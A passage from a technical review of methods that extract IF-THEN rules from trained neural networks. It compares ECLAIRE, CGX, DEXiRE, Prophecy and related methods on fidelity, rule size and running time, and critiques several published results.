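By this measure, four steps are better than either one or ten. But the bound overstates the error of fine trees, because a mistake about one of the thresholds on d matters only within its own step, so the best tree probably has more than four steps. A method that runs out of time or memory has to use a coarser tree, whether or not it is the best one.

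On MiniBooNE, the high settings produced smaller rule sets than ECLAIRE's, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call them "overpruned" because they performed worse on the test data. On Letters, REM-D produced its largest rule sets despite the coarse trees, with about ten terms per rule. In the repeat with CART, with μ set to 20% of the examples, DeepRED's rule sets shrank to 66 rules on average, but their fidelity was only 9%.

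These comparisons change the task or the tree-growing algorithm along with μ. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published results for a range of μ values only for ECLAIRE on MiniBooNE, where raising μ sharply reduced the number of rules but sometimes also reduced fidelity.

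## Rewriting each hidden layer directly in terms of the inputs

DeepRED and REM-D rewrite each layer in terms of the one below it, so errors compound and rules multiply. ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, instead rewrites rules about any hidden layer directly as rules about the inputs. CGX, published in 2023, does the same but learns its rules differently and discards those that don't help.

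### How ECLAIRE works

1. Run the training examples through the network. Record the activations in every hidden layer and the class the network predicts.
2. Pick a hidden layer and learn rules, normally with C5.0, that predict this class from the layer's activations.
3. Take each rule's premise and label every training example by whether the whole premise holds.
4. Learn rules that predict this label from the input features. Keep the ones that conclude "true" and give them the class of the original rule.
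5. Do the same for every other hidden layer and pool all the input rules.

The pool classifies new inputs by an unweighted vote, with a default class.

For the network with units c and d in its first hidden layer and a and b in its second, step 2 might produce the rule "IF a > 0.5 AND b ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1". DeepRED would grow one tree to predict whether a > 0.5 and another to predict whether b ≤ 0.6, both from c and d. ECLAIRE gives each example a single label, which is "yes" only if both terms hold, and grows one tree to predict that label from x₁ and x₂. ECLAIRE extracts separate rules about c and d for the first hidden layer, which predict the network's class and do not depend on the rules about a and b.

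If the tree for the premise has three "true" leaves, three input rules replace the original rule. A second premise with five such leaves adds five more, making eight. In general, two premises with N₁ and N₂ replacements produce N₁ + N₂ rules, whereas term-wise substitution multiplies the alternatives within each premise.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues illustrate this with one premise of two terms and another of three. If every replacement had three alternatives, ECLAIRE would produce 3 + 3 = 6 rules and term-wise substitution would produce 9 + 27 = 36, before cleaning. The actual reduction may be smaller, because a whole premise can have a more complicated shape than one of its terms and so need more alternatives.

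### Two approximations at any depth

An ECLAIRE rule can go wrong in two places. The rules learned in step 2 may not match the network's predictions, and the input rules learned in step 4 may not match the premise they replace. A network with ten hidden layers has more rules to rewrite than one with two, but each rule still involves at most these two approximations.

Suppose again that every tree is wrong on 2% of inputs and that a single premise describes class 1. ECLAIRE's error bound for the rules from one hidden layer is then 4%, with 2% from the layer's own tree and 2% from the substitute. DeepRED's bound in the same example, with no shared terms, was 26% for two hidden layers and over 100% for five. With ten premises instead of one, ECLAIRE's bound would rise to 22%, but it still wouldn't depend on depth.

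The comparison favors ECLAIRE because it assumes that ECLAIRE's trees are as accurate as DeepRED's. A unit in the fifth layer applies an activation function to a weighted sum of fourth-layer activations, so its boundary is a plane in terms of those activations. The four earlier layers bend that boundary when it is expressed in terms of the inputs. ECLAIRE has to describe the bent boundary in one hard step, while DeepRED uses five fairly easy steps, and which method is more accurate depends on the network.

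Pooling the layers can also correct some mistakes. If each of five layers had one vote and was wrong on 4% of inputs, at least three would have to be wrong on the same input for the majority to be wrong. That can happen on at most 6.7% of inputs, or 0.06% if the layers' mistakes were independent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing ECLAIRE to a random forest, which averages many trees grown on different views of the data. In ECLAIRE, however, each rule votes, so a layer whose rules overlap heavily can outvote the others.

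### The running-time theorem

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time. Let N be the number of training examples, d the number of hidden layers and m the size of the largest layer. Suppose the tree-growing algorithm takes time proportional to at most Nᵖmᵠ. ECLAIRE's running time then grows no faster than

d × N^max(3, p + 1) × mᵠ.

For C5.0, they take p = 2 and q = 1, which gives dN³m.

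The proof bounds the running time by counting the leaves of each tree. A tree grown on N examples has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer yields at most N rules, each with at most N − 1 terms. Checking one rule on every example takes about N² steps, so checking all of them takes about N³. Growing a new tree for each of the N premises takes N times as long as growing one, which accounts for the p + 1. The layers don't interact, so the total time is the sum of the times for each layer, and the layers can be processed in parallel.

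The theorem requires a tree-growing algorithm that works from the top down, as C4.5, C5.0 and CART do, and runs in polynomial time. It doesn't guarantee a readable result, because the same counting argument allows up to N replacements for each of N premises in every layer, or dN² rules in total. The cubic growth is a worst case. In one experiment on MiniBooNE, using half of the training data roughly halved the extraction time, whereas cubic growth would have cut it to an eighth.

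### Results against REM-D and DeepRED

The table gives averages over five train-test splits. DeepRED's fidelity was within one percentage point of REM-D's on every task.

| Task | REM-D fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | μ for ECLAIRE | ECLAIRE rules | REM-D time (s) | ECLAIRE time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.2% | 91.4% | 2 | 87 | 116 | 4 |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 92.3% | 94.7% | 5 | 48 | 155 | 61 |
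| Ductal or lobular | 89.4% | 89.4% | 9 | 30 | 129 | 54 |
| MAGIC | 81.1% | 87.4% | 50 | 396 | 356 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 87.3% | 94.6% | 0.08% of examples | 1,485 | 2,981 | 2,931 |
| Letters | 4.0% | 55.7% | 8 | 1,219 | 1,577 | 473 |

ECLAIRE outperforms REM-D most on the tasks where REM-D could finish only with very coarse trees. REM-D's minimum split size was 14 times ECLAIRE's on MAGIC and about 30 times on MiniBooNE. ECLAIRE's ability to use finer trees is a real advantage, but these results don't show that its substitutions are more accurate at the same level of detail.

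The ER task comes closest to a fair test, because both methods used μ = 5. ECLAIRE's fidelity was 2.4 points higher and varied far less between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points against 2.1 for REM-D. The two methods tied in fidelity on the ductal-lobular task. ECLAIRE's AUC was 2.9 points higher there, but this lead was smaller than the variation between splits. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, and class imbalance affects it less than accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the higher AUC shows ECLAIRE was more faithful, but they calculated AUC from the true labels, so it doesn't measure agreement with the network.

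ECLAIRE's time savings range from a factor of 28 on XOR to almost nothing on MiniBooNE, where it grew much finer trees. On the ER task it used more memory than REM-D, which the researchers attribute to running several threads at once.

On XOR, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules for a task that four can describe, although its rules rarely tested any feature other than the two that matter. Some of this repetition arises because each of the three hidden layers contributes its own version of the same regions and the algorithm never merges them.

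### Why ECLAIRE did badly on Letters

ECLAIRE matched the network on only 55.7% of letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that rare premises are the cause. The 16,000 training examples cover 26 letters, or about 615 examples per letter. C5.0 produced roughly 18 rules per letter when trained directly on the network's outputs. If it needs 18 here too, the average premise holds for about 34 examples, or 0.2% of the total, and a tree that always predicts "false" is almost never wrong. Giving the rare label more weight helped slightly.

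ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3% when CART replaced C5.0. Its premises should have been about as rare as before, since there were still 26 letters to separate, so rarity alone can't explain the lower fidelity with C5.0. C5.0 was a poor choice for this dataset even without a network. Trained on the true labels, it reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for CART. Rare premises may explain why ECLAIRE with C5.0 was 4.6 points less faithful than C5.0 rules learned from the network's outputs, but that gap disappeared with CART. The drawback of using CART was the size of the rule set, which had 3,706 rules with about 12 terms each.

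A variant called ECLAIRE* also adds a set of rules from the input layer to the pool. This raised fidelity on Letters to 64.7% with C5.0 and 88.8% with CART, and the CART version produced about 4,800 rules.

### Using only some of the hidden layers

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested several ways to shrink ECLAIRE's output on the MiniBooNE network. In one test they extracted rules only from every third hidden layer, so from at most two of the network's five. The running time and the number of rules fell by about half, and fidelity barely changed.

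This allows a shorter explanation, but it undercuts the comparison with a random forest. If the five layers made different mistakes, removing three of them should have weakened the vote noticeably. The layers probably make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because the same tree-growing algorithm describes all of them using the same inputs and examples.

Two other simplifications lowered fidelity only slightly more. Halving the training data lowered it by at most half a percentage point and roughly halved the size of the rule set. Dropping the least reliable quarter of the intermediate rules, ranked by how often each was right when its premise held, also had little effect.

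The results depend heavily on μ, which has to be tuned for each task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend values between 0.001% and 0.01% of the examples. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own MiniBooNE experiments, where runs with μ below 0.05% exceeded the six-hour limit.

### How CGX-dec works

Hemker and colleagues wanted much smaller rule sets. Their method has two versions. CGX-ped learns rules only from the network's outputs, and CGX-dec starts from those rules and tries to improve them using the hidden layers.

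1. Learn rules that predict the network's class from the inputs.
2. Label each training example by whether these rules disagree with the network.
3. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the disagreements from the layer's activations.
4. Replace each hidden-layer rule with a conjunction of input conditions. To find it, turn every input feature into yes-or-no conditions such as x₁ > 0.5, form candidate conjunctions, and pick the one whose truth value differs from the hidden rule's on the fewest examples.
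5. Add the new rule only if it raises the rule set's fidelity.

ECLAIRE describes the entire network once per layer, whereas CGX-dec uses the hidden layers only to repair mistakes. If nothing in a hidden layer helps, CGX-dec leaves the starting rules unchanged. Fidelity therefore can't fall on the examples used in step 5, although it could on new ones.

Hemker and colleagues don't explain how a rule that predicts a mistake gets its class. The rule learner that CGX adapts produces rules for one class only, and an input that satisfies none of them gets the other class. If CGX-dec keeps this form, adding a rule can only turn a "no" into a "yes", so it could fix cases that the starting rules missed but not their false alarms.

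### Column generation

CGX learns its rules with an adapted version of the column generation method from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). This method treats the choice of rules as an optimisation problem over all possible conjunctions, whereas a decision tree is built one split at a time, without revising earlier splits.

The algorithm aims to minimise a loss equal to the number of positive examples that satisfy no rule plus, for each negative example, the number of rules it satisfies. Each rule has a complexity of 1 plus its number of terms, and the rules' total complexity may not exceed a limit C. With 100 yes-or-no conditions there are about 10³⁰ possible conjunctions, far too many to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds others as needed.

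1. Solve the problem for the current conjunctions, allowing fractional choices such as "half of rule 3". The solution assigns a price pᵢ to each positive example, which is high if covering that example would reduce the loss, and a price λ to each unit of complexity.
2. Search for a new conjunction for which

   (negative examples covered) − (sum of pᵢ over positive examples covered) + λ × (complexity)

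   is below zero. Adding it can improve the solution.
3. Repeat until the search finds no such conjunction. Then solve the problem once more with every rule either fully in or fully out.

For example, a conjunction with two terms has a complexity of 3. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the conjunction covers three negative examples and ten positive ones weighted 0.5 each. The result is 3 − 5 + 1.2 = −0.8, which is negative, so the algorithm adds the conjunction.

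On small datasets, this procedure can prove that a rule set is optimal or nearly optimal. On larger ones, Dash and colleagues use time limits, random samples and a faster approximate search. Hemker and colleagues changed the complexity term so that users can penalise the number of rules and the number of terms separately.

Numerical features first need a fixed list of thresholds. Dash and colleagues used the nine values that divide each feature's data into ten equal parts. On the XOR task, whose features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the middle value falls almost exactly on the true threshold of 0.5. If CGX uses a similar list, the XOR task suits it unusually well.

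### CGX-dec's results against ECLAIRE

Hemker and colleagues compared the two methods on four of the tasks above and on FICO, a dataset of 10,459 home-equity credit applications used to predict who will repay.

| Task | ECLAIRE fidelity | CGX-dec fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | CGX-dec rules | ECLAIRE terms | CGX-dec terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87 | 3.6 | 263 | 10.4 |
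| MAGIC | 87.4% | 91.5% | 392 | 7.4 | 1,513 | 11.6 |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 94.7% | 94.7% | 48 | 5.9 | 138 | 21.8 |
| Ductal or lobular | 89.4% | 89.6% | 30 | 6.8 | 75 | 32.2 |
| FICO, as printed | 66.5% | 92.4% | 161 | 5.1 | 298 | 13.4 |

The reduction in size is the clearest result. Hemker and colleagues report a reduction of more than 80% in the number of terms, which holds for every task except ductal-lobular, where the reduction is 57%. The MAGIC count of 11.6 terms is probably a little too low, because it is identical to the count for CGX-ped, which had 2.4 fewer rules on average, and extra rules must add terms. The true count is likely at least 14, still about a hundredth of ECLAIRE's.

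The fidelity figures are less reliable. In the FICO row, ECLAIRE has 66.5% fidelity and 84.9% accuracy. That accuracy isn't credible for this dataset. In *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested seven methods on it, and the best, a random forest, reached 73.1%. The accuracy of Hemker and colleagues' network was only slightly above 70%. The two numbers are almost certainly swapped, and so are those for C5.0, printed as 72.7% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy. With the figures swapped back, ECLAIRE's fidelity is 84.9%, and CGX-dec's lead over it shrinks from 25.9 points to 7.5.

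On the other four tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity and accuracy exactly match those in the 2021 paper, including the standard deviations. Hemker and colleagues trained new networks with a different tuning procedure, so a fresh run of ECLAIRE would be very unlikely to give identical results. They probably copied the old figures, in which case the table compares explanations of different networks.

The XOR results support this. CGX-dec's rules were wrong on 3.3% of inputs but disagreed with the network on 7.6%, so the network was wrong on at least 4.3%. Its accuracy was at most 95.7%, while the network in the ECLAIRE paper averaged 96.6%. Because the two networks differ, a one-point difference in fidelity between their explanations means very little.

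The XOR rules describe the task well, but they are a poor guide to where this network fails. By the same numbers, even if the network shared every mistake the rules made, it would have been wrong on a further 7.6% of inputs, so the rules omit at least 70% of its mistakes.

### The stability test

Hemker and colleagues also claim that CGX is more stable than tree-based methods. When they ran CGX and ECLAIRE repeatedly on the same network and data with different random seeds, only CGX returned the same rules every time.

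Users would want the same answer from running the same analysis twice, but the test leaves out the more important source of instability, which is a change in the examples. Lawless and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the training data can alter the rules that column generation produces, as they can with other rule learners. CGX may therefore explain the same network differently to someone with a slightly different sample of patients.

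Another test compared the features the rules used with the features that SHAP and LIME ranked as most important to the network. Both methods estimate how much each feature influences a prediction. CGX-dec's ranking was closer than ECLAIRE's to the SHAP and LIME rankings on every dataset. This is some evidence that CGX-dec's rules rely on the same features as the network, though SHAP and LIME are approximations too.

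### Does CGX reduce error propagation?

CGX and ECLAIRE both use direct substitution, so they pass each hidden-layer rule through the same number of approximations. Hemker and colleagues, however, count ECLAIRE among the recursive methods and credit part of CGX's performance to its "direct" substitution. Their contrast is fair for DeepRED and REM-D, but not for ECLAIRE.

CGX's individual substitutions may well be less accurate than ECLAIRE's, because ECLAIRE can replace a premise with a whole set of rules, while CGX-dec selects the best single conjunction. For the diagonal boundary x₁ + x₂ > 1, the best single conjunction is wrong on a sixth of inputs. CGX-dec can tolerate such errors because step 5 discards any replacement that doesn't raise fidelity.

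Few rules pass the filter. On XOR, CGX-dec added none, so substitution did not contribute to its one-point lead over ECLAIRE there. On the other four tasks, the final rule sets had on average only 1.5 to 2.4 more rules than the sets they started from.

CGX-dec differs from ECLAIRE in its starting rules, its rule learner, its use of the network's disagreements as labels, its substitution procedure and its filter. Hemker and colleagues changed all of these together and report no experiment that isolates the effect of any one. The simplest test would be to run ECLAIRE with column generation instead of C5.0, an option Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already mentioned. Another test would be to add the filter to ordinary ECLAIRE. I think the rule learner is probably the main reason for the smaller rule sets, since most of CGX-dec's final rules come from its first step.

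### Later methods

Other systems still use ECLAIRE as a component. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), for instance, uses it to extract rules from agents that learn by trial and error, after another network picks out the objects in an image.

Geng and colleagues tested NEUROLOGIC, which rewrites hidden conditions one at a time, on four of the same tasks, using only the last hidden layer. For each class, it selects the units whose activations best separate that class from the rest, learns rules about those units, then grows a C5.0 tree from the inputs for each condition in those rules. Its fidelity was 90.3% on XOR, 92.7% on the ER task, 92.0% on ductal-lobular and 90.8% on MAGIC. These figures are lower than the published ones for CGX-dec on three tasks and higher on one, by about two points or less.

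NEUROLOGIC took 1 to 17 seconds to extract rules. Geng and colleagues report 9 to 463 seconds for CGX and 6 to 240 for ECLAIRE. CGX was slowest on the breast cancer tasks, which have about a thousand features. This is consistent with Hemker and colleagues' warning that CGX's running time depends heavily on the number of features.

The claim that NEUROLOGIC's rules are far shorter than CGX's is based on an error. For ductal-lobular, Geng and colleagues list an average of 2.7 terms per rule for NEUROLOGIC and 27.8 for CGX. But 27.8 is the total for a whole set of 5.2 rules, an average of 5.3 terms per rule, and it belongs to CGX-ped, not CGX-dec. Both methods average 3.7 terms per rule on the ER task, and on XOR, NEUROLOGIC's rules are more than twice as long as CGX's.

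Trieu and Son compared their chained rules with ECLAIRE's on XOR. Their rules were 92.6% to 94% accurate, compared with the 91.8% reported in the ECLAIRE paper. The comparison can't show whether a chain accumulates more error, because their networks had only one hidden layer, where both approaches involve two approximations. They also didn't measure how often the rules agreed with the network. Their "fidelity" compares the accuracy of the rules with the accuracy of the network.

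Their experiment exposed a weakness in ECLAIRE, whose accuracy for one network design ranged from about 65% on one test group to 99.5% on another. In the 2021 experiments on networks with three hidden layers, the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 2.6 points. Voting between layers might explain the difference, since a network with one hidden layer has no other layer to outvote a bad set of rules. But the two sets of experiments also used different networks and may have used different settings for C5.0.

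## Changing the network, or leaving the rules at the hidden layer

ECLAIRE and CGX change how the rules are rewritten. Other methods either change the network first, so that its hidden units are easier to describe, or leave the rules at a hidden layer without rewriting them.

### Removing inputs before extraction

The mildest change is to remove inputs the network hardly needs. DeepRED can do this as an optional first step, borrowed from RxREN, an extraction method that Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published in 2012. The step tests how well the network performs without each input, then removes the least important inputs one at a time until accuracy has fallen by a set amount. It removes an input by setting its weights to zero and does not retrain the network.

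In a trial on an MNIST network, Zilke measured what this did to the network's own errors:

| Inputs left | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 657 | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| 580 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 465 | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| 355 | 11.6% | 12.5% |

About a quarter of the pixels could go at almost no cost.

In the main experiments, Zilke and colleagues let pruning lower accuracy by up to 5% or 10%. The 5% setting gave fewer terms than no pruning in every comparison, and the 10% setting usually gave even fewer. In eight of 13 cases, DeepRED finished only because of pruning. Fidelity showed no clear trend: at the 10% setting it fell sharply on MNIST, on the letter dataset it varied, and on artif-I the 10% setting gave both the shortest and the most faithful rules.

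The artif-I result is odd because the definition of its classes uses all five inputs. One of the defining rules requires x₃ > x₄ > x₅, a comparison that trees can only approximate, though just 7% or so of inputs get their class from that rule alone. The 10% setting may have removed x₄ and x₅, and with them the hardest part of the trees' task. If so, the extracted rules would still disagree with the original network on roughly those 7%.

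Input pruning leaves the hidden layers as hard to describe as before. It also adds a discrepancy with the original network. If pruning lowers accuracy by five percentage points, the pruned network must classify at least 5% of inputs differently from the original. Fidelity includes this discrepancy only when it is measured against the original network.

### Retraining the network for extraction

DeepRED extracted perfect rules from a hand-built network for the eight-input XOR function, also called parity. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, tried to repeat this with networks of the same shape that had learned the function by ordinary training. When DeepRED was given only some of the input combinations, its rules never classified more than half of the others correctly. Its decision trees for the first hidden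 layer used most of the inputs and overfitted.

The hand-built network has few connections, and each unit is either on or off. González and colleagues therefore retrained ordinary networks to have these two properties.

- **Fewer connections.** The algorithm removes one connection, retrains the network, and keeps the change if training accuracy stays within 1% of its original value. Otherwise it restores the connection. It starts where few neighbouring connections have gone, which spreads the removals across the network.
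- **Extreme activations.** The units use tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A penalty during retraining pushes each unit's average distance from zero towards 0.99. The algorithm raises the weight of this penalty in steps until accuracy starts to fall.

They also added a step to DeepRED to limit the spread of errors. After each tree, and again between substitutions, it tries deleting a rule, dropping a term or merging two rules, and keeps the best change if it makes the rule set more accurate. They report no comparison with and without this step, so its effect is unknown.

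The test used 20 Boolean functions with 6 to 14 inputs. Nineteen were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT, and the other was parity. Each network had three hidden layers and learned its function perfectly from all the input combinations before any retraining.

One of the functions was "(x₁ AND x₃ AND x₅) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₀ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅)". The rules that described the first hidden layer in terms of the inputs contained 35 terms for the original network and 8 for the retrained one. Both sets were exact, so in this case retraining made the rules shorter but no more accurate. After merging and cleaning, the original network gave six rules, one of them a duplicate, and the retrained network gave only the two in the definition.

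When the trees could learn from every input combination, retraining likewise reduced the number of intermediate terms in general but did not substantially change accuracy. Retraining helped when the trees learned from only some of the combinations. With a quarter of them, DeepRED's rules for the retrained networks, which had fewer connections, predicted the rest better than C4.5 trained directly on the data for 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, DeepRED and C4.5 did not differ significantly. No version predicted more than half of the unseen combinations correctly for parity, the problem that had prompted the work.

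The two kinds of retraining also work against each other. Removing connections concentrates more of the network's logic in each remaining unit, which then needs several thresholds. When González and colleagues allowed only one threshold per unit, at zero, accuracy clearly fell for networks retrained only to remove connections. Networks also retrained to push their activations to the extremes did well with one threshold, but they kept more of their connections. One threshold was also enough for the original networks, so pushing activations to the extremes mainly repaired a problem that removing connections had caused.

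These are small, noise-free tasks on which a network can reach perfect accuracy. A network trained on patient records may lose more accuracy when its connections are removed.

### DEXiRE: rules from a binary copy

DEXiRE makes a copy of the network in which every hidden unit can have only two values, and leaves the original unchanged (Contreras, Marini and colleagues, 2022, *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*).

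1. Record the original network's predictions on the training examples.
2. Copy the network and replace its hidden layers with binary ones, whose units output only 1 or −1. Train the copy a little further to recover accuracy.
3. Record the binary activations. For each class and layer, find the units that most consistently take a particular value. Contreras and colleagues call this the class's activation pattern.
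4. Learn rules about these units, treating 1 as true and −1 as false. Delete rules that are inconsistent or rarely apply.
5. Learn rules that predict the first hidden layer's binary activations from the input features. For two classes, an extra trainable layer finds a threshold for each feature. For more classes, a decision tree does.
6. Substitute the rules into one another until only input features remain, and filter the result.

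Binary units remove several sources of error described earlier. The extraction algorithm doesn't have to choose thresholds for hidden units, or build separate trees for h > 0.5 and h > 0.3 that might contradict each other. Rules between two hidden layers can be exact, without using a staircase to approximate a diagonal boundary, because binary units have only finitely many combinations of values. Exact rules may still be long, especially for a unit that computes an M-of-N expression. Rules that describe the first hidden layer in terms of the inputs still need the staircase approximation, because the input features are continuous.

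The largest change is that the rules now describe the copy. If the copy disagrees with the original network on 3% of inputs, and the rules disagree with the copy on 5%, the rules may disagree with the original on up to 8%. Contreras and colleagues measure fidelity against the original, so their figures include both kinds of disagreement. They don't report how often the copy and the original agree, which would show whether making the units binary or rewriting the rules causes more of the disagreement.

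They compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on six small datasets:

| Dataset | DEXiRE fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | DEXiRE terms | ECLAIRE terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 90% | 93% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Banknotes | 95% | 95% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 86% | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Digits | 79% | 81% | 44.8 | 81.0 |
| Iris flowers | 95% | 89% | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Wine | 87% | 84% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Neither method is clearly more faithful. DEXiRE is ahead on three datasets, behind on two and tied on one. The paper's text gives 90% for Iris, but its table gives 95%. The Iris and wine datasets have fewer than 200 examples each, so a few examples can shift the result by several percentage points.

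DEXiRE's rule sets are shorter on four of the six datasets. Contreras and colleagues report up to 74% fewer terms, but that figure comes from a run on the digits dataset with only 43% fidelity, and they calculated it by dividing the difference by the average of the two term counts. The reduction relative to ECLAIRE's count is 54% in that run and 45% in the run shown in the table, where DEXiRE's fidelity is close to ECLAIRE's.

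DEXiRE still has a threshold to tune, since it deletes rules that apply to too small a share of their class's examples. On digits, the default minimum of 60% gave 43% fidelity. Lowering the minimum to 25% raised fidelity to 79% and added only seven terms. People write the same digit in several ways, so a rule that covers one way of writing a 7 may be needed even if it applies to well under 60% of the sevens.

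DEXiRE was faster on every dataset, though only slightly on banknotes. On Iris, Contreras and colleagues report 0.9 milliseconds for DEXiRE and 177 for ECLAIRE. Because 0.9 milliseconds is too short to include the extra training of the copy, the reported times probably leave that training out.

Most of these networks were tiny, and making them binary simplified them further. In the binary copy for the breast tumour data, only three of the ten units in the first hidden layer ever changed value, and only one of the three in the second. The rules between the layers had almost nothing to describe, and nearly all the difficulty was in predicting those three first-layer units from the 30 features. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how errors would build up in a wide binary network.

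The activation patterns describe the copy, though Contreras and colleagues also present them as an account of how the original network decides. Further training can change what a unit responds to, so a unit in the copy may no longer have the same function as its counterpart in the original, even if the two networks always predict the same class.

### Other binary networks and simplified copies

This problem disappears if the network in use is itself binary. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, extract rules from binary networks that classify images. Each rule describes a small patch of the image, so its length depends on the size of the patch, not the whole image. The rules come directly from the network in use rather than from a separate copy, but the user has to accept a binary network from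 the start, which may be less accurate than an ordinary one.

*ERIC* (2020) reduces each filter in a convolutional network to true or false and builds decision trees between layers, much as DeepRED does. Even with only two values per filter, extraction can become intractable as layers are added, because the combinations of conditions multiply.

*Bern2Edge* (2026) also extracts rules from a substitute network, but builds it from Bernstein polynomials instead of binary units. The substitute is a smaller "student" network trained to imitate the original. On Adult, a census dataset, rules extracted from networks of this type were 84.5% to 87.2% accurate, against 84.3% to 84.6% for the networks themselves. The comparison favors the rules because their accuracy is measured only on inputs that at least one rule covers, which may be easier to classify.

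### Prophecy: stopping at a hidden layer

If the rules stay at a hidden layer, there is no chain of substitutions to compound errors. Prophecy, a tool from researchers at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, works this way. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the method, which was first published in 2019.

The user chooses a layer, usually one near the output, and a property of the output, such as "the network predicts 5" or "the network's prediction is correct". Prophecy records the layer's activations on many inputs, either as numbers or as on or off, and grows a decision tree that predicts the property from these activations. It keeps only the pure leaves, those whose training examples all have the same label. Each path to a pure leaf becomes a rule of the form IF these hidden units have these values THEN the property holds.

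Most such rules describe only part of a class, so judging them takes two measures. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule's premise for which its conclusion is true. Recall is the share of inputs for which the conclusion is true that also satisfy the premise. On an MNIST network, a rule for the digit 5 had a test precision of 100% and a recall of 78%, while a rule for the digit 2 had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 18%.

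A rule that is pure on the training examples may still fail on new ones when there are many units and few examples. Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to find out when it confuses cars and trucks. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images. A rule for wrong answers was right on every training image it covered, but on new images its precision was 36% and its recall 8%.

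### Proving a rule

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule using a solver called Marabou. Marabou takes a network and a list of constraints, and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

For the digit 5, the tool runs nine checks, one for each other digit. The first is whether any input satisfies the rule's premise but gets a higher score for 0 than for 5. If Marabou finds no such input for any of the nine digits, the rule is proved. Any input it does find is a counterexample.

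The proof covers only some of the images that satisfy the rule's premise. The tool first finds the training images that satisfy the premise and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and activation among them. Marabou searches only within these ranges, so an image with a pixel outside its range can satisfy the premise and still get a different prediction.

If the first attempt fails, the tool narrows the search by fixing the layer's activations to those of a single training image. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels. This last attempt always succeeds because it only confirms the network's prediction on one image, so a user has to check which attempt produced the proof.

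Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds on the first attempt. For the rule about 2, it ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. The first proof was probably easy because the rule for 5 is about the network's last layer, which has one unit for each digit. The rule requires the unit for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the unit for 1 to be at most 1,237, so 5 must score higher than 1 for any image that meets the rule. Similar limits rule out every other digit except 9. The rule for 2 is about the layer before, so the solver had to work through another set of weights.

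### The feature-guided analysis replication

A rule about hidden units is more useful if its conclusion is something a person can recognise. Gopinath and five co-authors introduced feature-guided analysis in 2023, which finds rules such as "IF these hidden units have these values THEN the runway's centre line is visible". People label the images with the features, and a decision tree links the labels to the activations.

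Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the results. They had to write their own code and use other networks, because the original code and one of the two datasets were not public and the other network was not available. Their networks classified MNIST digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma. For each feature, they kept the single pure rule that covered the most training examples. The table gives averages over the features:

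| Network | Study | Test precision | Test recall | Terms per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway tracking | Original | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road scenes | Original | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST digits | Replication | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | Replication | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The precision was much higher in large part because the features were easier. In the original study, the features were things like shadows and parked vehicles, which the networks had not been trained to report. In the replication, every feature was a class or a group of classes, such as "the digit 3" or "a digit with a loop". Before growing the trees, Formica and colleagues also removed the images that the network had misclassified.

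Six of the ten rules for single digits first require the network's last layer to give the predicted digit a minimum score. Such a rule amounts to "if the network gives 3 a high score, the image shows a 3."

The lymphoma labels are another problem, because the dataset has labels for whole images but not for the small patches the network sees. Formica and colleagues labelled the patches with a published network's predictions and kept those with a confidence above 95%. The network they analysed has the same design. The 99.4% is therefore closer to a measure of fidelity on easy cases than of diagnostic accuracy.

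A second MNIST network, LeNet-5, gives a better test because its rules use only the two hidden layers before the scores. Precision was again 99.6%, and recall rose to 82.3%. For lymphoma, using a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, raised recall to 84.0%.

Recall also depended on the training data. When Formica and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on seven different parts of the dataset, average recall ranged from 75% to 85%. For five versions of the lymphoma network, it ranged from 67% to 90%. Precision never varied by more than 2.3 points. A single rule of this kind is usually right when it applies, but the share of cases it covers may change substantially after retraining.

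### What the reader loses

The rule for the digit 0 in the first MNIST network has 22 terms. The first requires unit 116 to exceed 16.14, and the last requires unit 42 to exceed −6.06. A reader cannot tell from such a rule which features of the input matter, or whether the network relies on something it should ignore, such as a hospital's label in the corner of a scan.

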